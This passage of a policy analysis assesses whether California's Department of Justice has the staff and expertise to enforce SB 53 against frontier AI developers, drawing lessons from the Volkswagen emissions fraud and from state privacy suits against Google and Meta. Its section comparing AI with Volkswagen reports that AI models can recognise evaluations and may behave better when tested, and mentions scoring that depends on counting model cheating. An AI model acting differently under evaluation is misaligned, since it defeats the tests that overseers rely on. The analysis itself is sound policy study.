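Under the governor's proposal, the whole department would have 6,093 positions (Legislative Analyst's Office, *The 2026-27 Budget*, 2026), so the SB 53 staff would make up about one in 760. The ratio exaggerates how small the team is, because most of the department does unrelated work. It runs the state's criminal-history database, seizes guns from people who are no longer allowed to own them, and represents state agencies in court. Even within the Public Rights Division, consumer protection is only one of twelve sections.

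Funding for the eight positions also came late, with the fiscal year that began on July 1, 2026. That was six months after SB 53 took effect and almost five months after the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Hiring takes more time: a state procurement team that sought five posts in the same budget cycle expected to fill them between September and January and to reach full capacity in April 2027. In August 2026 the California Department of Justice was trying to fill "numerous attorney positions" around the state, according to its *Current DAG Vacancies* (2026). Some of the eight SB 53 posts may therefore have been empty when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November.

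### SB 69 and the search for technical staff

On August 20, 2025, the Assembly's appropriations committee considered both SB 53 and SB 69, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney to give the department expertise in AI. SB 69 would have required the attorney general to designate an AI team, recruit or train lawyers and technical staff who understood machine learning, and report to the legislature every year. The team would have worked with universities, civil rights groups and other state agencies. McNerney argues in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise" to fully understand AI.

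The department estimated that the programme would need 28 staff and cost $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). The estimate included consultants to train the department's AI staff. The $7 million works out at about $250,000 a position, the same as the original estimate for SB 53. The 28 staff would have worked in several parts of the department, including the criminal law division and the general counsel's office, so only some of them would have been available for a case against an AI developer.

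The bill had little visible opposition. Two Assembly committees approved it, 14 to 0 and 12 to 0, and the privacy committee had no opponents on file. That committee's analysis also lists a 35 to 0 vote in the Senate, but the senators were probably voting on an earlier version about subsidies for cleaner cars. The AI text dates from June 23, 2025, and CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, shows that earlier versions dealt with those subsidies and the board of a regional rail authority.

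The Consumer Federation of America's *SB 69 Letter of Support* (2025) supports the bill on the practical ground that enforcers have to understand how an AI system works before they can know what evidence to collect. The group was thinking mainly of bias in lending, hiring and health care. The point applies at least as well to capability tests, because an investigator who has never heard of a scoring rule for refusals would not think to ask for one.

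The appropriations committee held the bill on August 29, and CalMatters shows no action after that date. Given the lack of opposition, the committee most likely held it because of cost. In September the legislature passed SB 53, a technically demanding law that the department has to enforce without the programme that would have helped it do so.

Bonta went ahead with a version of his own. By mid-November 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to a law firm's client note, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026 he told Reuters that the office was "beefing up" its in-house knowledge through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) gives no headcount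 or budget for the programme and names none of its staff. No appointment of an AI expert appears to be public. The final budget's list of new money for the department does not include the programme, so it presumably relies on existing staff and on the positions for SB 53 and the other new AI laws.

In its request for staff to enforce AB 853, which covers the labelling of AI-made images, video and audio, the department said it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate disclosures, detect violations and investigate deceptive AI practices at the scale the law required. The department had good reason to stress its weaknesses, since it was asking for money. But labels are much easier to check than tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so an office that struggled with labels would need help with those tests.

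In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom named a group of outside specialists to carry out his executive order on AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Their appointment does not fill the gap in Attorney General Bonta's office, because the attorney general is elected separately and the group's job is to carry out the governor's order.

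### How many hours per developer

The budget allows a rough estimate of the staff time available for each company. The estimate assumes that eight companies count as large frontier developers under SB 53, which is a guess based on the handful of American companies that clearly qualify and a few others that may. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave, so eight employees provide 14,400 hours, or 1,800 for each developer.

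An estimate based on the department's own costs is lower. In the year to June 2025, the department spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on cases and other work arising from federal policies, or $221 an hour. The SB 53 request includes $250,000 for outside consultants. If that sum is part of the $2.2 million, about $1.95 million remains for staff, enough for roughly 8,800 hours at the same rate, or 1,100 for each developer. The hourly rate probably covers supervision and other overheads that the simpler calculation leaves out.

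Either way, the state has between 1,100 and 1,800 hours a year for each developer. Legal secretaries and IT specialists will work some of those hours, and others will go to whistleblower complaints. The remaining hours are more than enough for publication checks. OpenAI issued system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, and a lawyer could compare all four with SB 53's list of duties in a few weeks. A records check takes far longer, because someone has to negotiate the subpoena, read the records and question the people who wrote them.

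The department's request for gambling investigators included two attorneys and a legal secretary, whom it expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At the same ratio, the SB 53 staff could handle two to four cases at once if four of the eight are attorneys. Four cases would be optimistic, since a frontier developer can spend far more on its defence than most gambling sites and has more technical records to produce.

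Specialist time is much scarcer. For the law on social media warning labels, the department expected expert witnesses in computer science to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, the $250,000 for SB 53 consultants buys 250 to 500 hours a year, or about 31 to 63 hours for each developer, roughly a week of one specialist's time. Spent on a single case, it would buy one expert full-time for six weeks to three months. That might be enough to help the lawyers check a company's records, including which logs to request and how to spot a missing run. It would not pay for a serious challenge to the validity of a company's tests, in which experts on each side examine the design and raw results.

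The department can exceed these budgets when a case is important enough. It had $16.7 million available in 2025-26 for its work on federal policies, but that work had cost more the year before, and the department expected to need $34 million. The legislature responded by adding $10 million a year. However, lawyers assigned to those cases can't work on others, and one of the department's usual reserves is nearly empty. The Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from consumer cases and pays for new ones, was projected to fall from $216 million at the end of 2024-25 to $1.9 million two years later, mainly because it lent $280 million to the state's general budget. Repayment is due around 2027-28. The general budget pays for SB 53's eight positions, so this shortage doesn't threaten them, but it could affect a large suit under consumer-protection law.

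### What the state can pay

A 2024 state job advertisement on Careers in Government, *Consumer Protection Attorney*, offered between $7,506 and $16,391 a month depending on grade, or about $90,000 to $197,000 a year. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research and engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, excluding shares. The state salary is for a lawyer, but a state technologist's pay has to fit into the same public salary structure. Someone who can judge a frontier model's safety tests could probably earn at least twice as much at the company that ran them as in a state job.

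The department does pay market rates when it hires experts by the hour. At $500 an hour, $250,000 buys 500 hours from an outside expert. The same sum covers the full annual cost of an average SB 53 position, which provides about 1,800 hours. An in-house technologist would give the office more than three times as much work for the money, and would be available when staff were deciding whether to open a case. But it is hard to find one who will accept the salary. One person also can't cover biology, cybersecurity and machine learning equally well, so the office would still need outside experts for particular cases.

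### Other states and specialist bodies

There is little public data on AI staff in other states, but few attorney general's offices are close to California's in size. In 2024, Texas set up a team within its consumer protection division to enforce its privacy laws. Such a team knows how to investigate technology companies, but enforcing privacy law does not prepare its staff to judge a test of cyberattack ability. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, joined Bonta for the Reuters interview and called harm from AI and social media "the consumer protection fight of our time". He expected it to be bigger than the fight over opioids, in which the states largely worked together against the companies. A small office without a technologist would most likely join an AI case in the same way and depend on whatever expertise the lead states had, so a shortage in California would affect much of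 the country.

New York's new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and charge frontier developers for its costs. California's SB 53 has no such fee, although the Legislative Analyst's Office notes that the state usually makes an industry pay for its own regulation. Fees cover, for example, the entire $757 million proposed for the department that licenses doctors, accountants and other professions. Enforcement of SB 53 instead competes with schools and health care for money in a state with persistent deficits.

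California has also built a specialist regulator. Its Department of Financial Protection and Innovation sought $14 million a year to keep 55 positions for a consumer-finance law, according to the department's *Continuation of California Consumer Financial Protection*. That is nearly seven times the staff that the Department of Justice has for SB 53. But the finance law covers far more companies, so the SB 53 team may well have more people per company.

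Government bodies built specifically for AI are much larger. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Not all of its staff work on enforcement, since the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe, but it has the people to check a test's validity itself.

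The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year, roughly forty times what California's Department of Justice receives for SB 53. The institute cannot compel companies to do anything and depends on agreements with developers for access to their models. The California department can demand a company's internal records but has few people who could interpret the technical ones. The institute has also shown that a government can recruit specialists for less than the laboratories pay. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

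### Does a small team invite capture?

Capture happens when an enforcer comes to share the views of the industry it oversees, and it doesn't require bribery. An office that cannot interpret a safety test has to ask someone to explain it, and most of the people who can explain it work for a developer, used to work for one, or hope to. In the Codex dispute, for example, a lawyer with no specialist colleague might accept OpenAI's answer about long-range autonomy because nobody in the office could suggest a follow-up question. The pay gap makes this worse, since a technologist who learns the subject at the state's expense can double their salary by leaving for one of the companies under investigation.

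Those who think a small team is enough can reply that SB 53 covers so few companies that a handful of capable people can follow them all. The team would need to win only a few well-chosen cases, because other developers' lawyers will read the settlements. They can add that much of the work, especially in a records check, is ordinary litigation.

A generalist office is also somewhat better protected from industry influence than a specialist agency, because its lawyers deal with many industries and do not depend on the goodwill of any one of them. Around the start of December 2026, for example, Bonta sued Kalshi, a prediction market, over sports betting, according to the California Department of Justice's *Read the California DOJ Weekly Newsletter* (2026). An agency that dealt only with AI would hire from the laboratories, lose staff to them, and need their cooperation every week.

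Bonta has so far shown little sign of undue sympathy for the industry. His office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January 2026 over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok. In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

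Both cases followed events that had already made the news. Choosing cases well is harder when no scandal has drawn attention to the problem. A misleading sentence about a biology test, on page 40 of a system card, produces no victims and no headlines. To catch it, someone has to read the card, know what a sound test would look like and notice that something is missing. Limited expertise is therefore more likely to distort which cases the office brings than how hard it fights them. Two specialists who read every system card on the day of release would solve much of that problem. At about $250,000 each, they would cost less than the department received in the same budget to enforce warning labels on social media.

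## Volkswagen and the falsified emissions tests

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met legal pollution limits in the laboratory but greatly exceeded them on the road. This is the clearest example of a company whose product complied with the rules only during tests. Specialist regulators with their own laboratories had to approve each model before sale, yet they missed the fraud for about seven years.

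### How the software cheated

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it must submit the results of standard emissions tests and describe any device that changes how the pollution controls work. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, issues a separate approval.

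During the standard tests, the car drives on rollers in a laboratory while instruments analyse its exhaust. The driver follows a sequence of speeds that federal regulations specify. The main test lasts 1,874 seconds, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Because the sequence is fixed, results are comparable between cars, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

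Volkswagen's software used that knowledge to recognize tests. According to the EPA's notice of violation, it monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can reach highway speed without anyone turning the wheel, which almost never happens on the road. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. At other times it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

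Volkswagen developed the software deliberately, with help from IAV, an engineering firm it half owned, which later pleaded guilty. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, IAV admitted that Volkswagen supervisors had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the stricter US limits and attracted enough customers. That November, a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV engineer for help. The engineer drew up a change to software called the "acoustic function", which staff also called "cycle beating". Engineers then drove cars in California to check that it worked, and in 2008 IAV employees gave one of their managers a detailed summary of it.

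An investigator who obtained that summary in 2008 could have exposed the fraud without testing a car, but nobody outside had a reason to ask for it. The EPA told its inspector general that diesels were too small a share of the market to merit extra scrutiny, that Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and that the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests. Outside experts agreed there had been no clear red flag. In 1974, however, Volkswagen had failed to disclose two devices that altered the pollution controls on about 25,000 cars. It settled that case for $120,000, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

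### The road study

The engineers discovered the problem without looking for fraud. European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, and expected diesels sold under the stricter US rules to prove it. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and awarded it about $69,000.

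In spring 2013, the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW from rental agencies and a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. The team's report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), describes fitting each car with a portable system that analysed the exhaust as the car moved. The equipment, including bottles of gas for the analysers, weighed roughly 150 kilograms in each Volkswagen. Before testing, the team checked the cars for fault codes and found none.

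All three cars drove five routes in California, covering a highway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. The Passat also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes, compared with the limit | In CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
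| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Part of the Los Angeles route followed the streets that regulators had used decades earlier to design the main laboratory test. The Jetta's emissions were at least 15 times the limit on the kind of driving that test was supposed to represent. A cold engine could not explain the excess either, because the team started its road tests with warm engines.

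The laboratory results made the road results much harder to dismiss. If the team had tested the cars only on the road, Volkswagen could have blamed the equipment or two badly maintained cars. The team had first planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to southern California because it could find cars there, and arranged to use CARB's test facility. In the laboratory, it measured the Passat's emissions with the portable system and the facility's own instruments at the same time, to check that the two agreed.

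Even so, the study did not establish fraud. Thompson and colleagues called the cars Vehicles A, B and C and suggested technical reasons for some of the high readings, such as the periodic cleaning of the Jetta's soot filter. They warned that results from three cars did not support general conclusions about a type of vehicle.

### How the regulators got an admission

The team presented its data at a conference in San Diego in late March 2014, and CARB began to question Volkswagen. Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen’s Diesel Deception* (2015), a Reuters account of the investigation, describes more than a year of excuses. Volkswagen's engineers challenged the instruments' calibration and the test conditions. "Every time it was something different," said Stanley Young, CARB's communications director. In December, the company presented its own results, blamed "various technical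 issues and unexpected in-use conditions", and agreed to recall the cars for a software update.

CARB kept investigating after the recall, when many investigations would have ended. It tested the updated cars and found that their emissions had hardly improved. Its engineers then examined diagnostic data from the cars' computers and found that the cars ran more cleanly when cold than when warm, the reverse of normal. On July 8, 2015, CARB shared its results with Volkswagen, which still insisted that the problem was technical.

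The regulators could also keep Volkswagen's next models off the market. The EPA threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 diesels, and CARB could do the same in California. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted the scheme only when it became clear that neither agency would approve the cars without an adequate explanation. A company representative told an EPA official about the deception on August 21, and Volkswagen confirmed it on a conference call on September 3.

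CARB and the EPA made the case public on September 18, in an announcement covering about 482,000 cars (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). A week later, CARB told all manufacturers that it was checking their cars for undisclosed devices (California Air Resources Board, *Defeat Device Screening*, 2015).

Because CARB could withhold approval, the burden was on Volkswagen. CARB only had to show that the company's explanations didn't fit the data and then wait, without finding the cheating code or proving who had ordered it. That still took engineers who could reject each excuse by running another test. A lawyer told that "our calibration was off" would have needed an expert even to know whether the claim was plausible.

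### What the attorneys general did

State attorneys general got involved after Volkswagen's admission, when the main technical dispute was over. Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, Tennessee and Washington led a joint investigation, according to Shoreline Area News' *AG* (2016). They settled on June 28, 2016, nine months after the public announcement. Volkswagen agreed to pay the states more than $570 million, calculated at $1,100 a car, for breaking their consumer-protection laws. Automotive World reported that the company put the total at about $603 million for 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

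The states claimed that Volkswagen had marketed and sold the cars without disclosing that they contained illegal software. The Connecticut Attorney General's *State Consumer Protection Claims Settled in Agreement with Volkswagen over Emissions Fraud* (2016) describes this as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. Volkswagen had advertised "clean diesel" and had already admitted that the cars were not clean, so the attorneys general did not have to measure any exhaust. The settlement also included $20 million towards their investigation costs and a fund for training and future cases, according to the D.C. Attorney General (2016).

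Three weeks later, New York, Massachusetts and Maryland sued under their environmental laws over more than 50,000 cars, according to WGBH's *States' Lawsuits Say VW Execs Ran A Cover-Up Of Diesel Emissions Cheating* (2016). Volkswagen had blamed a small group of people, but New York added its own allegation, based on internal company documents, that the deception had lasted nearly a decade and involved senior executives, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State lawsuits allege Volkswagen diesel deception had deeper roots*. The state's lawyers could check these records well without knowing how to test an engine. Volkswagen later settled environmental and remaining consumer claims with ten states, according to My Auto World's *Volkswagen Reaches Agreement with 10 U.S. States*.

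Most of the punishment came from federal cases. A settlement worth up to $14.7 billion paid for buybacks, repairs and environmental programmes. It also resolved a consumer-fraud suit that the Federal Trade Commission, like the states, had filed after Volkswagen's admission (Legal Planet's *Major Settlement Announced in Volkswagen Emissions Fraud Litigation* (2016)). Volkswagen also agreed to pay $4.3 billion in federal criminal and civil penalties. The $603 million for the states' consumer claims was about 3% of these two federal sums combined.

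University engineers found the excess emissions, specialist regulators forced the company to explain them, and generalist lawyers helped to punish it. An attorney general who had read the road study in May 2014 could have sent Volkswagen a subpoena, and the 2008 summary shows that incriminating records existed. But the study covered only three unnamed cars and contained no accusation, so a busy office would have had little reason to pick it out. The office also could not have counted on getting the documents. The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty* include obstruction of justice, because the company had destroyed records of the scheme.

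### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI models can also recognise tests, according to the system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A good score may therefore be a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour with customers than it appears, just as the Jetta's laboratory result was a poor guide to its emissions on the highway.

Nothing in either card suggests that the developer deliberately programmed its model to behave differently in tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars. A model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training without any engineer intending it, so an investigator might search the company's files and find no plan to cheat, but deceptive-practices law doesn't usually require one. If staff knew that a model behaved better when it recognised a test, and the system card reported the score without mentioning this, a state could argue that the omission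 misled readers. That argument is harder to make against Anthropic and OpenAI because they have published warnings about the problem.

The lack of a legal limit on model capabilities is a bigger obstacle. Volkswagen's cars had to meet a government emissions limit, so nobody had to debate how much pollution was acceptable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no comparable limit on what a frontier model may be able to do, so the only thresholds an attorney general can enforce under them are those the developer sets for itself.

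A model's abilities are also harder to measure than a car's emissions. Nitrogen oxides are a physical quantity, so two instruments attached to the same exhaust pipe should give nearly the same reading. No reference instrument exists for a model's abilities, which is why METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so widely with how it counted cheating. Narrower claims are easier to check. If a developer states that a model refuses a certain kind of request, an outsider can test this for less than the cost of a road test to Seattle by sending the request a thousand times and counting the refusals.

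The comparison with Volkswagen holds best on access, because anyone can pay to use a released model, usually for less than the price of renting a car. But the West Virginia team rented its Jetta and could test it without Volkswagen's involvement, whereas a closed model normally runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see the requests and change the model or its filters between tests. Its public safeguards may also hide what the underlying model can do. Outside testers cannot access models used only inside the company, although SB 53 covers some of their risks. A model with downloadable weights is closer to the rented car, because the tester can keep an unchanged copy.

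California also cannot withhold approval from a frontier model, because SB 53 does not require approval before release. A developer can keep selling a model while disputing an outsider's results. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to intervene, and the state would bear the burden of proof.

After the scandal, the EPA began to vary its tests and measure emissions on the road, and it soon accused Fiat Chrysler of also using an illegal device. Unpredictable tests should help with AI, but perhaps less, because a model may react to general signs that a situation is artificial, and even a new test can contain those signs. The nearest equivalent to a road test is comparing a model's behaviour in evaluations to its behaviour with real customers. The developer holds most of the records needed for this. An attorney general could subpoena them, but would have to protect users' privacy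 and would need technical help to decide which conversations were comparable to the tests.

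## Google, Meta and the states' privacy suits

The states' privacy suits against Google and Meta are a better test than the Volkswagen case of what generalists can do without help from specialist regulators. Those regulators had already forced Volkswagen to confess when the attorneys general sued it. The United States has no national regulator devoted to privacy, so the states built the Google and Meta cases themselves, with outside law firms and paid experts.

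### How Google's tracking came to light

Two settings in a Google account can store a user's location. Location History, which is off by default, keeps a map of where a signed-in phone goes, even when its owner isn't using a Google service. Web & App Activity, which is on by default, stores what people do in Google's products, including where they were when they did it. Turning off one has no effect on the other. Yet for years Google told users on a help page, "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored."

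K. Shankari, a graduate researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in a blog post that her Android phone had asked her to rate a shopping trip to Kohl's although she had turned Location History off. The Associated Press (AP) followed up. Nakashima (2018), in *Google Tracks Your Movements, Like It or Not*, reported that the AP could not reproduce her experience exactly but found other Google apps saving locations. Even a search for "chocolate chip cookies" could store the user's precise latitude and longitude. A Princeton researcher confirmed the findings on several Android phones, and the AP found the same behaviour on iPhones.

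Users could test Google's claim without access to its systems, because the stored locations appeared on a page in their own accounts. They could turn Location History off, go for a walk and check the page. The claim was also unusually easy to check because Google either stored the places or did not. Google told the AP that it described its settings clearly. A pop-up did warn that other services might still save some location data, but users saw it only if they paused Location History on Google's website.

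### Arizona's suit

Arizona's attorney general, Mark Brnovich, opened an investigation after the AP story and sued Google in May 2020 under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. Before suing, his office questioned Google employees under oath, starting in July 2019, and obtained written answers to its investigative subpoenas. The Arizona Attorney General's *Separate Statement of Facts in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2020) sets out what the office learned.

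Some of that evidence would have been hard to get from outside Google. Before 2015, Web & App Activity stored a user's location only as an area about the size of a neighbourhood. Google then stored exact coordinates until April 2019, and acknowledged that it had not updated the relevant parts of its privacy policy to reflect the change. The state also asked Google to identify anything in the account set-up process before 2018 that told users Web & App Activity collected their location. Google pointed to a screenshot that did not mention the setting.

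The internal messages were more damaging. Google held a crisis meeting on the day of the AP story, according to KSAT's *Google location tracking tactics troubled its own engineers* (2020). One employee wrote that "Location off should mean location off". A software engineer joined "the list of Googlers who didn't understand how this worked". According to an older document, which the head engineer for Location History circulated in February 2017, Google collected location through so many channels "that even Google engineers and PMs [product managers] don't fully comprehend it". If Google's engineers misunderstood the settings, a judge could easily believe that ordinary customers had too.

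Google's main argument for ending the case was that Arizona's law covers only deception "in connection with" a sale or advertisement, and that it collected location data after customers had bought their phones. In the Superior Court of Arizona's *Ruling* (2022), Judge Timothy Thomason left most of that question for trial. But he rejected the state's theory about sales of advertising space and called the state's argument about sales "at times, somewhat strained", according to Fox Business' *Google must face Arizona lawsuit against tracking services, judge rules*. An AI developer could raise the same defence over a system card for a model that people use free of charge. SB 53 avoids the problem because its ban on false statements does not depend on a sale.

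### What the experts argued about

Arizona named five experts and Google at least three, according to MLex's *As trial against Google looms, Arizona attorney general releases expert reports* (2022). Colin Gray, an interface design specialist at Purdue University, charged the state $200 an hour. Joel Steckel, a marketing professor at New York University, charged Google $1,075 an hour and had help from a consulting firm's staff.

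One of the state's experts, the computer scientist Douglas Schmidt, had published a study in 2018 of the data an Android phone sent to Google. Steckel (2022), in *Expert Rebuttal Report of Joel H. Steckel, Ph.D*, objected that the study covered one phone, carried by one person for one day, with Location History turned on. Schmidt (2022), in *Expert Rebuttal Report of Douglas Craig Schmidt, Ph.D*, replied that the phone's software collected much of this data without any action by the user, so other people's phones would do the same. That is a good answer about how the software behaves but a weaker one about the disputed settings, since the help page described what happened with Location History off.

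Schmidt also acknowledged that Google's internal documents revealed things he could not have known in 2018, including how Google estimated location from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Nielson (2022), in *Expert Report of Seth Nielson, Ph.D*, drew on testimony from Google's employees to conclude that the company used this information for advertising whatever settings a user chose. The AP's test could show that the help page was wrong, but finding out how much else Google was collecting required subpoenas.

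The sharpest dispute was over Google's own research. In *Expert Report of Colin M. Gray, Ph.D*, Gray (2022) cited internal user studies as evidence that people misunderstood the settings. Steckel answered that the studies were small and qualitative, and that Google had not used them to draw conclusions about its users in general. He then ran a survey experiment in which some people saw the August 2018 help page and others saw a later version that said Web & App Activity could also store location. The clearer text did not affect whether people turned that setting off.

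People may not have minded the tracking, or perhaps few people change a setting because of a help page. If the second explanation is right, Google's correction after the AP story protected hardly anyone. The survey could not have settled the case, because Arizona's law applies whether or not a practice deceived anyone.

This was the closest the case came to checking whether a test was valid, and the tests measured people's understanding rather than the software. An AI developer whose files contained a worrying evaluation could easily argue, as Steckel did, that the test was small and exploratory and that nobody had meant to base a conclusion on it. To answer that, a state would need an expert who knew how AI laboratories use such tests to decide whether to release a model.

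Google agreed to pay $85 million about three weeks before the trial, according to Axios' *Google settles Arizona location data suit for $85 million* (2022), so no jury had to choose between the experts. The Arizona Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) has a section headed "Settlement Payment and Assurance of Voluntary Compliance", but it deals only with the money. Google admitted nothing and did not have to change a setting, file a report or let anyone inspect its systems. The agreement sets aside $5 million for education, including programmes to teach attorneys general about consumer fraud and digital privacy.

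Three lawyers from Brnovich's office and two outside firms handled the case, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mark Brnovich Achieves Historic $85 Million Settlement with Google*. The outside lawyers received about $8.5 million in fees and costs, almost four times what California's Department of Justice receives in a year to enforce SB 53.

### The 40-state settlement

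Forty other attorneys general had begun investigating after the AP story. In November 2022, six weeks after Arizona settled, Google agreed to pay them $391.5 million. In the agreement, the Iowa Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, the states compare Google's help pages, set-up screens and privacy policies with what its software stored, and find that Google misrepresented the two settings from at least 2014 to at least 2019. Google did not admit the findings.

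These states got less money per resident than Arizona, but they also secured changes to Google's practices. According to the Oregon Department of Justice (2022), Google had to show users more information whenever they turned a location setting on or off, make the key facts impossible to miss, and explain its practices on a dedicated page. It also had to obtain express consent before giving a user's precise location to third parties, and automatically delete most identifiable location data within 30 to 180 days. Courthouse News' *Google reaches $392M settlement over location data* reports that Google must also submit annual compliance reports for four years.

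A company's report on itself is weak verification, as the help page had shown. The agreement also refers to a stronger check, an independent assessor's reports on Google's privacy programme, which a 2011 FTC order requires every two years. But that order was in force throughout the period the states' findings cover, and the investigations still began with a news story. An assessor reviewing a whole privacy programme may never compare one sentence on a help page with the data in a user's account. Likewise, the audits that lawmakers dropped from SB 53 might have caught a false claim only if someone had told the auditor to test specific claims.

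### Texas against Google and Meta

Texas, which did not join the 40 states, sued Google over location tracking in January 2022, at the same time as Washington, Indiana and the District of Columbia, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The suit also covered Chrome's "Incognito" mode, which Texas said let Google keep collecting data that users thought was private. A second suit that year concerned biometric identifiers, such as records of faces and voices. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) represented the state alongside Attorney General Ken Paxton's office.

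Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle both suits, and the parties completed the settlement in October. Google had won lower-court rulings in both cases earlier that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025). A Google spokesman said the deal resolved old claims about "product policies we have long since changed", and the company said the settlement required no new changes to its products.

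The case against Meta was about a face-recognition feature that Facebook introduced in 2011, which scanned the photos people uploaded and suggested whom to tag. Texas sued in February 2022 under a state law that forbids companies to capture a record of someone's face geometry for a commercial purpose without telling the person and getting consent. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, which Bloomberg Government describes as the largest sum ever obtained in a suit by a single state.

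Texas had to prove that the software made a record of face geometry, that Meta did so for a commercial purpose, and that it had not obtained consent. Only the first point is technical, and it depends on what the software extracted from a photo, which Texas could learn from Meta's engineers and design documents. Texas did not have to show that the system identified people accurately or that anyone had suffered harm. Two private firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith, worked on the case with the state's lawyers. The case settled before trial, so no jury decided whether Meta's face templates met the legal definition.

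Texas had much less technical work to do because the statute already prohibited capturing a face without consent. SB 53 does not reduce an enforcer's technical work in this way.

### How long the cases took and who checked the results

The table measures time in the Google cases from the AP story of August 2018, and in the Meta case from the feature's launch, because Facebook had announced the feature.

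| Case | Time to settlement | Level of checking | Changes required | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona and Google | 4 years, 2 months | Records check, plus a dispute over user studies | None | None |
| 40 states and Google | 4 years, 3 months | Records check | Clearer notices, limits on sharing and storage | Google's annual reports, for four years |
| Texas and Google | 6 years, 9 months, to the agreement in principle | Records check, as far as is public | No new product changes, according to Google | None public |
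| Texas and Meta | About 13 years, or 2 years and 5 months from the suit | Records check, as far as is public | None to the feature, which Meta had already closed | None public |

In each case the company had changed the disputed practice before it paid. Google removed the false sentence after the AP story, and in April 2019 it stopped storing exact coordinates through Web & App Activity. Facebook announced in November 2021, three months before Texas sued, that it would shut down face recognition and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but the settlements came too late to protect the people whose data the companies had collected.

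The delay would matter more with AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had replaced it with far more capable models by November. A case about that model would end in 2030 if it took as long as Arizona's. By then a court order about its safeguards would have little practical value, though a penalty could still deter the company from making similar claims about later models.

States can shorten the first stage by testing products themselves. In July 2025, California settled for $1.55 million with Healthline, a health-information website. The state's investigation found that the site kept sharing data with advertisers after readers had opted out, including the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular illness. A technologist can detect this by opting out, reloading a page and recording which companies the browser contacts. The state can repeat the test after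 a settlement, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's word. New Mexico's investigators also did their own testing, using decoy accounts, in a child-safety case against Meta.

### Bargaining power and technical understanding

Large settlements are poor evidence that an office understood the technology. Arizona's settlement came to about $11.50 per resident, while the 40 states accepted about $1.70 per resident for much the same conduct. Texas obtained about $44 per resident, although its settlement also covered private browsing and biometric data. Google's location settings were the same in all these states, so something other than the settings must explain most of the difference.

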